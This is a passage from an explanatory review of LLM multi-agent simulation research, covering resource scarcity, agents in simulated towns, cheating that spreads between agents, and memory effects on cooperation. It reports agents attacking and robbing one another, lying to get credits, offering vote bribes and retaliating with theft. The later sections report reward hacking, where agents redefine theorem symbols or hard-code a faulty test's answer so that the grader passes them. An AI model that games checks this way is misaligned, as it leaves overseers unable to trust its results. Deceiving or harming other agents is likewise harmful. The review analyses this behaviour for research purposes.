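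Rehm ran eight small and mid-priced models from 2025 and 2026, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times on each lake. The groups reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs on the first lake, 5% on the second and none on the third. The third lake's rules made failure almost inevitable, because it can't feed five agents for long. The first lake's result is more informative, because the models could ruin that fishery even with 15 units to spare every round.

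### When restraint is the mistake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated lake where agents can fish too little as well as too much, unlike GovSim, where an agent can hardly be too cautious. Villagers have to eat, and a run ends as soon as one of them starves or the fish run out. Agents choose how hard to fish on a scale from 0 to 1, may take a loss to punish each other, and vote on a shared policy. They aren't given the formula that links effort to catch, so they have to work it out from what happens.

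The fish grow back according to a standard equation from fisheries research:

*next stock = R + r × R × (1 − R/K)*

Here *R* is the stock left after fishing, and *K* is the most fish the lake can hold, 300. The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, at *r* × *K*/4 fish a round. At most, the harsh lake (*r* = 0.2) can replace 15 fish a round and the rich lake (*r* = 0.6) can replace 45.

Gupta and colleagues also varied each agent's starting personal rule. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They tested seven models in groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination.

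In the harsh lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer with altruistic rules, while the smaller models collapsed early whatever their rules. In the rich lake, the smaller models often did better with selfish rules, because altruistic agents sometimes fished so little that one of them starved. A selfish rule is in effect an instruction to fish more, which can help the group when the lake grows back quickly.

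DeepSeek-R1 did best in the rich lake and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted around 30 rounds. Example policies from the runs suggest that it mattered how quickly a group reduced its effort. A DeepSeek-R1 group and a GPT-4o group both began by calling for full effort. The DeepSeek-R1 group had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, but the GPT-4o group didn't do so until round 30.

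In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting rules for 2%. In the harsh lake, the model accounted for 6%, the rules for 2%, and the particular combination of model and rules for another 11%. Gupta and colleagues analysed the two lakes separately, so these percentages don't measure how much the lake itself mattered.

### Attack and robbery

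Under scarcity, agents look much more violent when the program lets them take each other's food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other on a grid with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. The percentages fit six trials per model (83.3% is five out of six), so they are less precise than they look.

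In longer runs with food on the grid, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and attacked only occasionally, so the model wasn't aggressive in general. In the trials without food, they never shared. This difference suggests that scarcity affected the model's choices, although the two worlds also differed in number of agents and run length.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up a survival instinct from human text, but the set-up allows a simpler explanation. The prompt lists everything an agent can do, including that it can "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy. With no food in sight, this is the only listed action that adds to an agent's supply, so a model may choose it as a sensible next move without any drive to survive. Attacking only delays the attacker's death, by at most 20 steps. GPT-4o's attack rate also fell to 16.7% when the researchers added a sentence telling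 it that it was a player in a simulation game.

They also told single agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when there was no poison, but did so in only a third of trials when there was. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison. Turning back may be self-preservation. But the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on poison would die soon, so an agent that cared only about the task might also have hesitated, because it couldn't collect the treasure if it died first.

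Robbery is the main source of conflict in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), where nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each start with two units of food and ten of land. Every day an agent eats one unit of food and can farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbery victim can fight back or concede, and one who concedes becomes the robber's subordinate in exchange for protection. In all four baseline runs, everyone ended up under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39.1% of actions before there was a ruler and 3.7% afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%, and trade from 13.2% to 22.8%.

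The farming rule in Dai and colleagues' simulation produces plenty of food, although they describe the starting position as one of scarcity. A day's harvest is the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so ten units of land yield an average of five units of food, five times what an agent eats. The prompt, rather than hunger, can explain why the agents robbed so much. It describes the agent as self-centred and free of ethical restraint, links status to winning fights, and instructs it to rob whenever its food falls below one unit. No agent donated anything in any run, which Dai and colleagues attribute to these instructions.

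The rules also explain much of the peace that followed. Submission is permanent, and an agent who submits brings along all of its own subordinates, so groups can merge but never split. Enough robberies will probably leave a single ruler. By then the prompt no longer lists fellow subordinates as possible targets, and robbing one's own subordinates earns no status. The fall in robbery therefore shows that GPT-3.5 agents respond to incentives, but it is weak evidence that they came to prefer peace.

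### Cooperation or conflict

Scarcity leads to such different results partly because the worlds reward different actions. An attack on Masumori and Ikegami's grid benefits the attacker at once, while sabotage in the Energy Society never benefits the saboteur. A fisher who holds back gains only if the others do the same. A model with the same tendencies would therefore have reason to behave differently in each world, even though resources are scarce in all of them.

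In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents draw on a pool of money that doubles each round up to a cap of $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, but it collapsed earlier and more often in groups where power was more unequal.

Instructions can also affect agents' behaviour more than the supply of resources does. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural environment. Agents without an assigned strategy could reach a balance, especially when each had few neighbours to fight. When agents had assigned strategies, some groups fought until one agent was left and others used up the environment.

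In Rehm's lakes, the same models face the same rules with different amounts of fish. Rehm let agents write laws as short programs that take effect if a majority votes for them. In the lake with plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the lake that could feed only four agents, the share rose from zero to 2.5%. Agents often proposed exiling somebody, but across all three lakes only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named a victim passed.

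Two changes each raised that 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs, but they produced very different societies, which survival rates alone would not show. In the first, Rehm gave the community a treasury of 100 units. After the lake shrank, the group was short by 7 units a round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so the treasury could cover the gap. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. In the second, Rehm switched on the models' extended reasoning, and all eleven successful groups removed members.

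Rehm then held a single exile law fixed and asked the models to vote on it 5,760 times, while varying the state of the lake, the person to be exiled and a short note in the prompt. Without a note, agents accepted their own exile in 4% of votes when fish were plentiful and in 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Under scarcity, acceptance rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with one about self-interest. When fish were plentiful, the same notes made a difference of less than 9 percentage points. The main effect of scarcity here was to make agents far more responsive to the motive in the note.

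## How do other agents change what a model does?

Agents learn about one another from their prompts, just as they learn about food or prices. A neighbour's theft appears in the prompt as an event, and a neighbour's code appears as an example to copy. Other agents can also change the world, for instance by burning down the library or passing a law. In Emergence World, the effects of other agents are easy to notice but hard to explain, because all of this happens at once.

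### Five towns with the same ten characters

Akkil and colleagues ran the same ten characters in five copies of the town. In each of four towns, a single model ran all ten characters. In the fifth, mixed town, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast ran three characters each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini ran two each. The map, rules, tools and starting credits were the same in all five.

The crime totals in the table below come from the company's announcement, where Akkil and colleagues first presented the results. The proposal counts for the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns come from Gizmodo, a technology news site.

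| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Lawmaking | Lies confirmed by records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after about 4 days | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | None after 7 days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 12 |

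The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but every agent in the Grok town died while all the Gemini agents survived, so crime alone can't explain why the Grok town collapsed. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but, according to the company, did too little to stay alive. Since agents depend on their peers' votes for credits, a tendency to do too little probably does more damage when all ten agents share it.

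The Claude agents almost always voted in favour, despite instructions in their prompt to weigh each proposal and not simply approve everything. The 98% may overstate how much they agreed. A proposal needed only six votes besides the proposer's own, and the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. Most proposals therefore probably passed as soon as the sixth vote came in, before up to three agents had voted.

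The Claude town had no crimes and the most confirmed lies. Nearly all the lies were appeals for credits by agents that still had some. One agent in the Grok town told others that its energy was at 0% while it held about 15 credits. But an appeal sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and the Claude town lasted much longer than the Grok town. Their daily rates were similar, at about 1.2 lies in the Claude town and 1.0 in the Grok town. The Claude figure also excludes 11 flagged statements from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see who would believe them.

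Few offers of corrupt deals led to a confirmed deal. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote deals and no completed bribes across all five towns. In the mixed town, one agent who received credits for a vote returned them and publicly rejected the deal.

### Two crime totals for the mixed town

Press reports gave 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 (158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 fires).

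The larger figure probably uses a broader definition of crime. The paper's stated definition covers only successful punches, thefts and arsons. The project's online documentation, also by Akkil and colleagues, includes intimidation in the same indicator. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, mentions dozens of failed thefts among the Grok town's 183 crimes. If the company counted the mixed town's crimes the same way, threats and failed attempts would account for much of the gap.

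The smaller figure also has problems. At least one of the 158 acts of violence was a threat, which the paper's definition excludes. The breakdown also attributes 28 fires to Flora, one of the Gemini agents, while the paper's account of the same run attributes 56 to Flora, including 12 on a single day. Using the higher number would raise the total to 265, still well below 352. The published figures can't be reconciled exactly, so any comparison between towns has to use the same counting method for each.

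### The same model in different company

The most useful way to see how other agents change a model is to compare the share of its actions that were violations in its own town with the share in the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% (3 of 8,168 actions) |

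Akkil and colleagues call this pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's rule-keeping depends partly on the norms that the agents around it follow. In their announcement, they go further than in the paper and suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, although they add that none of the findings are causal claims about the models. Both the paper and the announcement report one run per town. The researchers ran each version several times and say that the overall outcomes were consistent, but the individual numbers varied.

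Grok's tenfold fall, which looks like the strongest evidence, is hard to interpret because the two Grok populations had different jobs. In the mixed town, Grok ran only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox (a scientist, a tool designer and an intelligence specialist). In its own town it also ran Flora, whose role description recommends destabilising rivals, and Anchor, whose description calls for "physical confrontations". Gemini ran both of those agents in the mixed town. The trouble in the Grok town began when Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back at once. Within about 75 minutes, Flora had threatened Anchor and stolen Anchor's credits. A fair comparison would include only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox from each town and cover the same days, because the Grok town lasted only four.

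Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model, not the role. Kade, a risk researcher, broke rules in 3.6% of actions when Grok ran the character and in 0.07% when Claude did. This is good evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't show that the role has no effect, because characters on the same model also differed greatly. Among the mixed town's three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor 3. Blackbox, whose role description advises "Take what you can", committed nine of the ten Grok violations.

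Ten Grok agents could be more violent than three even if their norms were the same. If agents tend to hit back, one punch in a town full of them leads to more, whereas an agent who walks away ends the exchange. The logs from the Grok town show such chains, with punches leading to threats and then theft. Grok agents in the mixed town may have been just as ready to retaliate but had fewer occasions to do so.

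The two columns of the table may also count different things. Akkil and colleagues logged 70,489 actions, and their rates imply that about 16,700 of these were in the mixed town. Dividing each town's crime total by its rate gives another 17,400 actions for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns combined. That would leave 36,400 for the Claude town, or about 3,600 per agent, but Kade, the only agent there whose total the paper reports, took 1,826.

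The figures fit together much better if the rates for the single-model towns come from an automatic classifier, which also flagged failed attempts and mentions of crimes. It flagged 1,018 actions in the Gemini town, 414 in the Grok town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. Those counts leave about 2,000 actions for each Claude agent. This is an inference from rounded figures, and Akkil and colleagues say they don't use the classifier to measure such crimes. If the inference is right, Gemini's rate in its own town, based on its 683 crimes, was about 3.6%. Gemini would then have broken rules more often when mixed with other models, and Grok's rate would have fallen from about 2%, not 4.6%.

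### Drift or retaliation

The paper attributes Grok's good behaviour to the "low-violation majority" around it, but says the two Claude agents kept up their research amid a "high-violation majority" in the same town. Most of the agents were fairly law-abiding, since six of the ten broke rules in less than 1% of their actions, while Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. The two descriptions contradict each other, which shows a weakness in the theory of normative drift. If a fall in crime is evidence of good neighbours' influence and a rise is evidence of bad neighbours' influence, every possible result would confirm the theory.

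All three violations by Claude agents came from a single episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. The announcement's claim that Claude-based agents took up intimidation and theft therefore refers to one agent's response to another agent's arson.

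Retaliation matters to anyone deploying such an agent, because a test won't reveal it unless someone provokes the agent, for example by burning down its house. But retaliating is different from learning a norm. An agent that had come to accept theft would probably also steal from bystanders, or keep stealing after its quarrel ended. Kade's thefts fit the simpler explanation that the model's weights already contained some tendency to retaliate, which nothing in the Claude town triggered.

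Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run, by which time seven of the ten agents had died. Those deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which the announcement treats as a milestone. Such votes are less unusual than they sound, since agents in Rehm's fishing experiments accepted their own exile in 34% of votes when the lake couldn't feed everyone.

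### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Cheating on a programming or mathematics task is easier to study than crime in a town, because a program can check each submission. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which cheating spread among agents writing mathematical proofs for a program to check. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. They found the fraudulent proofs, and by 12:43 that day the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

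A case like this shows how a cheat can spread between agents, but not how much the bad example changed their behaviour, because the agents that find a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this point about an incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been more open to its influence than other agents.

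Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided the problem by choosing what each agent saw. Reward hacking means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design, predictions and analysis of each in writing beforehand, which prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played, and about 16,000 of these ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

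Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

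Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Between rounds, the program recorded every member's code in a shared file and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

### What assigned exposure adds

The contrast between 94% and 4% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because nobody assigned which agents in these live teams would see one. Teammates worked on the same problem, and cheating is more likely on some problems than others. On those problems, a teammate is more likely to have cheated in the previous round, and the agent is more likely to cheat whatever its teammates have done.

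Random assignment breaks this link in experiments on people. If a coin toss decides who sees the cheat, exposure can't depend on the difficulty of the problem or on a person's honesty. Vaid achieved much the same by planting a record and changing one feature of it at a time. Most comparisons used the same 14 problems, each run six times per condition, so easy and hard problems were equally common in both conditions. Since every agent in a comparison was a fresh copy of the same weights, one group couldn't contain more naturally dishonest agents than the other.

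The effect was smaller but still large with planted records. When Vaid raised the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to one, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. With three accepted cheats, the shares were 100%, 94% and 68%, respectively.

While only 7% of agents cheated alone, 44% of team members cheated even when they saw no cheat. In the live teams, a third of agents also cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to the team instructions rather than to being in a team. One sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence.

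### Permission, or a method that works

A teammate's accepted cheat suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed and shows them how to do it, which helps when no honest solution can pass the test.

To test whether permission mattered, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label had an effect but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, a second model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents still cheated. This supports the idea that a working method is useful to an agent however it is labelled.

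The effect may be only partly social. All 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Attributing the code to a teammate made a difference, but most of the effect came from having working, approved code in the prompt. In an earlier experiment, showing a cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating among lone agents from 4 to 12 in 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate didn't raise it further.

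Whether any of this had an effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. It could evidently identify the problem, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain why it didn't cheat. However, Vaid notes that another research team found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The models' ranking may depend on the task, and Vaid tested only one Claude model.

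Vaid also tested whether the change outlasts the example, which the story of Kade can't show. After solving one problem, agents received a new one with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem if their first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. The change seems to have stayed mostly in the text of the conversation, with little of it passed on through the notes.

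### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

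The 44% and 2% again compare agents whose exposure was mostly not assigned. Vaid chose where to put the planted cheater, which fixed the exposure of its six neighbours, but everyone else's exposure depended on how the cheating spread and how far the run had gone. Seeing honest agents fail also tempted agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

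Whether cheating spread depended on the problem. When networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network also contained a planted cheater. The 44% therefore shows what can happen on a problem that invites cheating and is not a general infection rate.

Good examples did less than explicit warnings. An honest agent's note in the shared record barely reduced copying, from 81 to 78 of 84 agents. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84, while a message from the cheater recommending the trick had no effect. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when the record had already marked it as accepted. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% without them.

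### Copies of one model playing each other

In most of these worlds, an agent's neighbours are copies of the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied that situation on its own, without memory or messages. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and had the two copies choose simultaneously in a game played once.

In one example, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. They earn 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In the equilibrium where the players randomise independently, each picks its favourite 60% of the time, so they match in only 48% of games and earn 1.2 each on average. Two copies that both settle on A earn 3 and 2, both well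 above 1.2.

Sinishaw and colleagues turned such results into a score. For outcomes at or above the benchmark it is

*score = (a − N) / (O − N)*

where *a* is the two players' combined payoff, *N* the combined payoff at the benchmark equilibrium and *O* the best combined payoff available. In the example, *N* is 2.4 and *O* is 5, so two copies that both choose A score 1. Below the benchmark, the score runs down to −1 for the worst outcome. The researchers also rotated the labels of the options, so that a habit of picking whichever came first couldn't pass for coordination.

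Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. The 11 open models did well mainly in games that rewarded matching choices. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, when the players had to choose different options. Copies that read nearly the same prompt tend to make the same choice, which is also how five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked over their forks in DPBench. Scores fell in games with two teams of two or three agents, and nearly every open model did worse than the benchmark when there were three options instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of the team games because of the cost.

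Since every player knew it was facing a copy, these scores can't show how much that knowledge contributed to them. Two copies may match because each expects the other to reason the same way, or because the same weights favour the same option.

### How identical agents settle on a habit or grow apart

Copies of a model that interact repeatedly can develop habits that no single agent had at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded both members of a pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name. Some names won much more often than others, even where agents with no history had shown no preference between them. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this bias, because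 it arose from how early matches and failures influenced later choices.

The population also switched from its convention to a different name once a large enough group of planted agents stuck to that name. This resembles the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, but the agents' incentives differed, which affects how to interpret the resemblance. Agents in the naming game earn their reward by matching the others, so following the crowd is a good strategy. Vaid's agents gained nothing from matching a teammate, but they could get a pass from the teammate's code.

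Interaction can also make copies less alike. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on a grid. The agents all ran on the same Llama 2 model and started with no assigned personality or memories. They moved around, exchanged messages with nearby agents and kept short memories of what had happened. They came to differ in their expressed emotions and in their answers to a personality test, and groups of neighbours began to share invented topics and hashtags.

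All ten agents shared the same weights, so the weights can't have caused these differences. Each agent started in a different place, and random sampling made their first words differ. An agent's neighbours replied to its words, and those replies went into its next prompt. Agents on the same model can therefore develop different characters without anyone writing biographies for them.

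## How does memory change what a model does?

An agent's past affects it only through the text included in its prompt. The simulation's designer decides who writes that text, how much of it the agent sees and when. These decisions can turn a model that nearly always cooperates into one that rarely does.

### Logs, notes and self-descriptions

The word "memory" covers three different things in these simulations.

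A log is a word-for-word list of recent events that the program keeps. In the repeated games that Liu and colleagues ran, one line of the log reads "R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0", which gives the round, the two players' moves and the agent's payoff. The program pastes the latest lines into every prompt and drops the oldest line whenever it adds a new one, so the agent does not choose what stays.

An agent's notes are kept in a store, and the agent sees only a few of them on any turn. Smallville's program picks them by score. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a simulated desert saw only an index of its notes and had to request an entry before reading it. Agents write their own notes, so their records of the same event can differ. In an example from *Agentsensus* (2026), a paper on memory for simulated story worlds, ten officers at a war council store ten separate accounts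 of it, which diverge as the agents paraphrase them.

Summaries and self-descriptions condense an agent's past into a shorter text. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, gave five agents full logs of the last five weeks, summaries of about 200 words for older weeks, and entries of about 50 words for the oldest. The agents in MicroVerse can rewrite a description of their own values, moral limits, personality and goals. It appears in every prompt, so a single sentence in it can affect every later decision, whereas a note can affect a decision only when the agent opens it.

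Logs are the easiest of the three to experiment with, because a researcher can lengthen or shorten a log without changing its wording.

### Up to 80 rounds of the same game

Liu and colleagues had seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, play four games with nine history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds, and repeated each combination three times. In the prompt, they told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round, and instructed them to maximise their long-run total and to reason in writing before choosing.

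In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 200 points and mutual defection gives each 100, while a player who defects alone gets 300 and the other gets nothing. In the Public Goods Game, three players each have one point, which they can put into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and cooperating means claiming 5. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 4, and one of the players can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

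Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of those 18 and two of the other 10.

| Cooperation rate (%) by rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
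| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In 15 of the 18 declines, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds. The other three all involved Mistral-7B, and the smallest was a drop from 37.8% to 34.8% in the Trust Game.

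The effect of a longer memory depends as much on the game as on the model. Only two of the seven models declined in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but six did in the Trust Game. GPT-OSS-120B was unaffected in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fell to 7.3% in the Trust Game. Testing a model in one game is therefore not enough to establish whether it is safe with a long memory.

Cooperation can also fall while the history is still short. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 84.9% with three rounds shown to 36.2% with five. Five rounds take up very little of a prompt, so the drop is unlikely to come from difficulty handling long text.

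Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to retaliation. Suppose one player defects once, perhaps through an unlucky random draw, and the other defects in reply. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, both defections soon drop out of it and the players can start afresh. If it shows the last 80, the defections appear in the next 80 prompts, and each new retaliation adds to them. If this explanation is right, the outcome should depend heavily on whether a player defects early, and repeats of the same game should differ more as the history grows. Repeats often do differ more with a longer history. In the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation was 0.2 points with two rounds shown and 24 points with 80.

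### Replacing the past

A longer log makes a longer prompt, and some models may simply handle long prompts badly. Liu and colleagues tested this possibility in the Trust Game by always showing 80 rounds and inventing most of them:

*visible history = (80 − X) invented rounds + X real rounds*

In each invented round, both players cooperate and earn 10. The real rounds are the most recent ones from the game in progress. The last column below comes from the main experiment, where the agents saw only two real rounds.

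| Cooperation rate (%) in the Trust Game | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The histories in the first two columns are equally long, so length alone can't explain the low rates in the first. All five models also cooperated more with the invented history than with two real rounds alone, so a long, friendly record itself increases cooperation, beyond the effect of removing bad memories. The word "curse" therefore describes only the effect of an unfriendly record.

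Part of the rise in cooperation is probably self-reinforcing. The two real rounds come from the same game, so once the invented rounds have led both agents to cooperate, the real rounds show cooperation too. The effect fades quickly as the agents see more real rounds. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, cooperation was back at 11.6% for Llama-4-Scout and 10.6% for Gemma. The real rounds always came last, though, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of defections from the effect of their position at the end of the list.

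A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the idea that the content of the memory matters. Liu and colleagues again kept two real rounds, but this time some of the 78 invented rounds showed both players making the lowest claim. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when all the invented rounds were friendly and 3.1% when they were mixed. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both cases.

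### A long memory against a short one

To see which player was responsible for a decline in cooperation, Liu and colleagues paired two agents running on the same model, one that saw 2 rounds of history and one that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the agent with the short history cooperated more in all five models they tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, at 32.3% with the short history and 4.2% with the long one.

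These gaps may partly reflect the players' roles, because Player 1 always had the short history in the reported pairs and the payoffs in the Trust Game differ between the roles. Swapping the two histories would show whether the roles contribute to the gaps.

The effect was less uniform in the Public Goods Game, which treats all players alike. When one agent with a short history played two with long histories, the short-history agent contributed far more than the others with GPT-OSS-20B (37.7% against 5.0%) and Mistral-7B (70.6% against 48.8%). The gap was about five points for Gemma and close to zero for the two Llama models.

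Liu and colleagues also argue that distrust spreads from an agent with a long memory to the rest of the group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this well. Its groups cooperated 47.4% of the time when all three agents had short histories, 28.2% when one had a long history and 15.9% when two did. But Llama-4-Scout's mixed groups cooperated about 89% and 90% of the time, more than its groups with only short histories (82.6%) or only long ones (45.8%), which doesn't fit the argument.

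### Looking ahead and reasoning in writing

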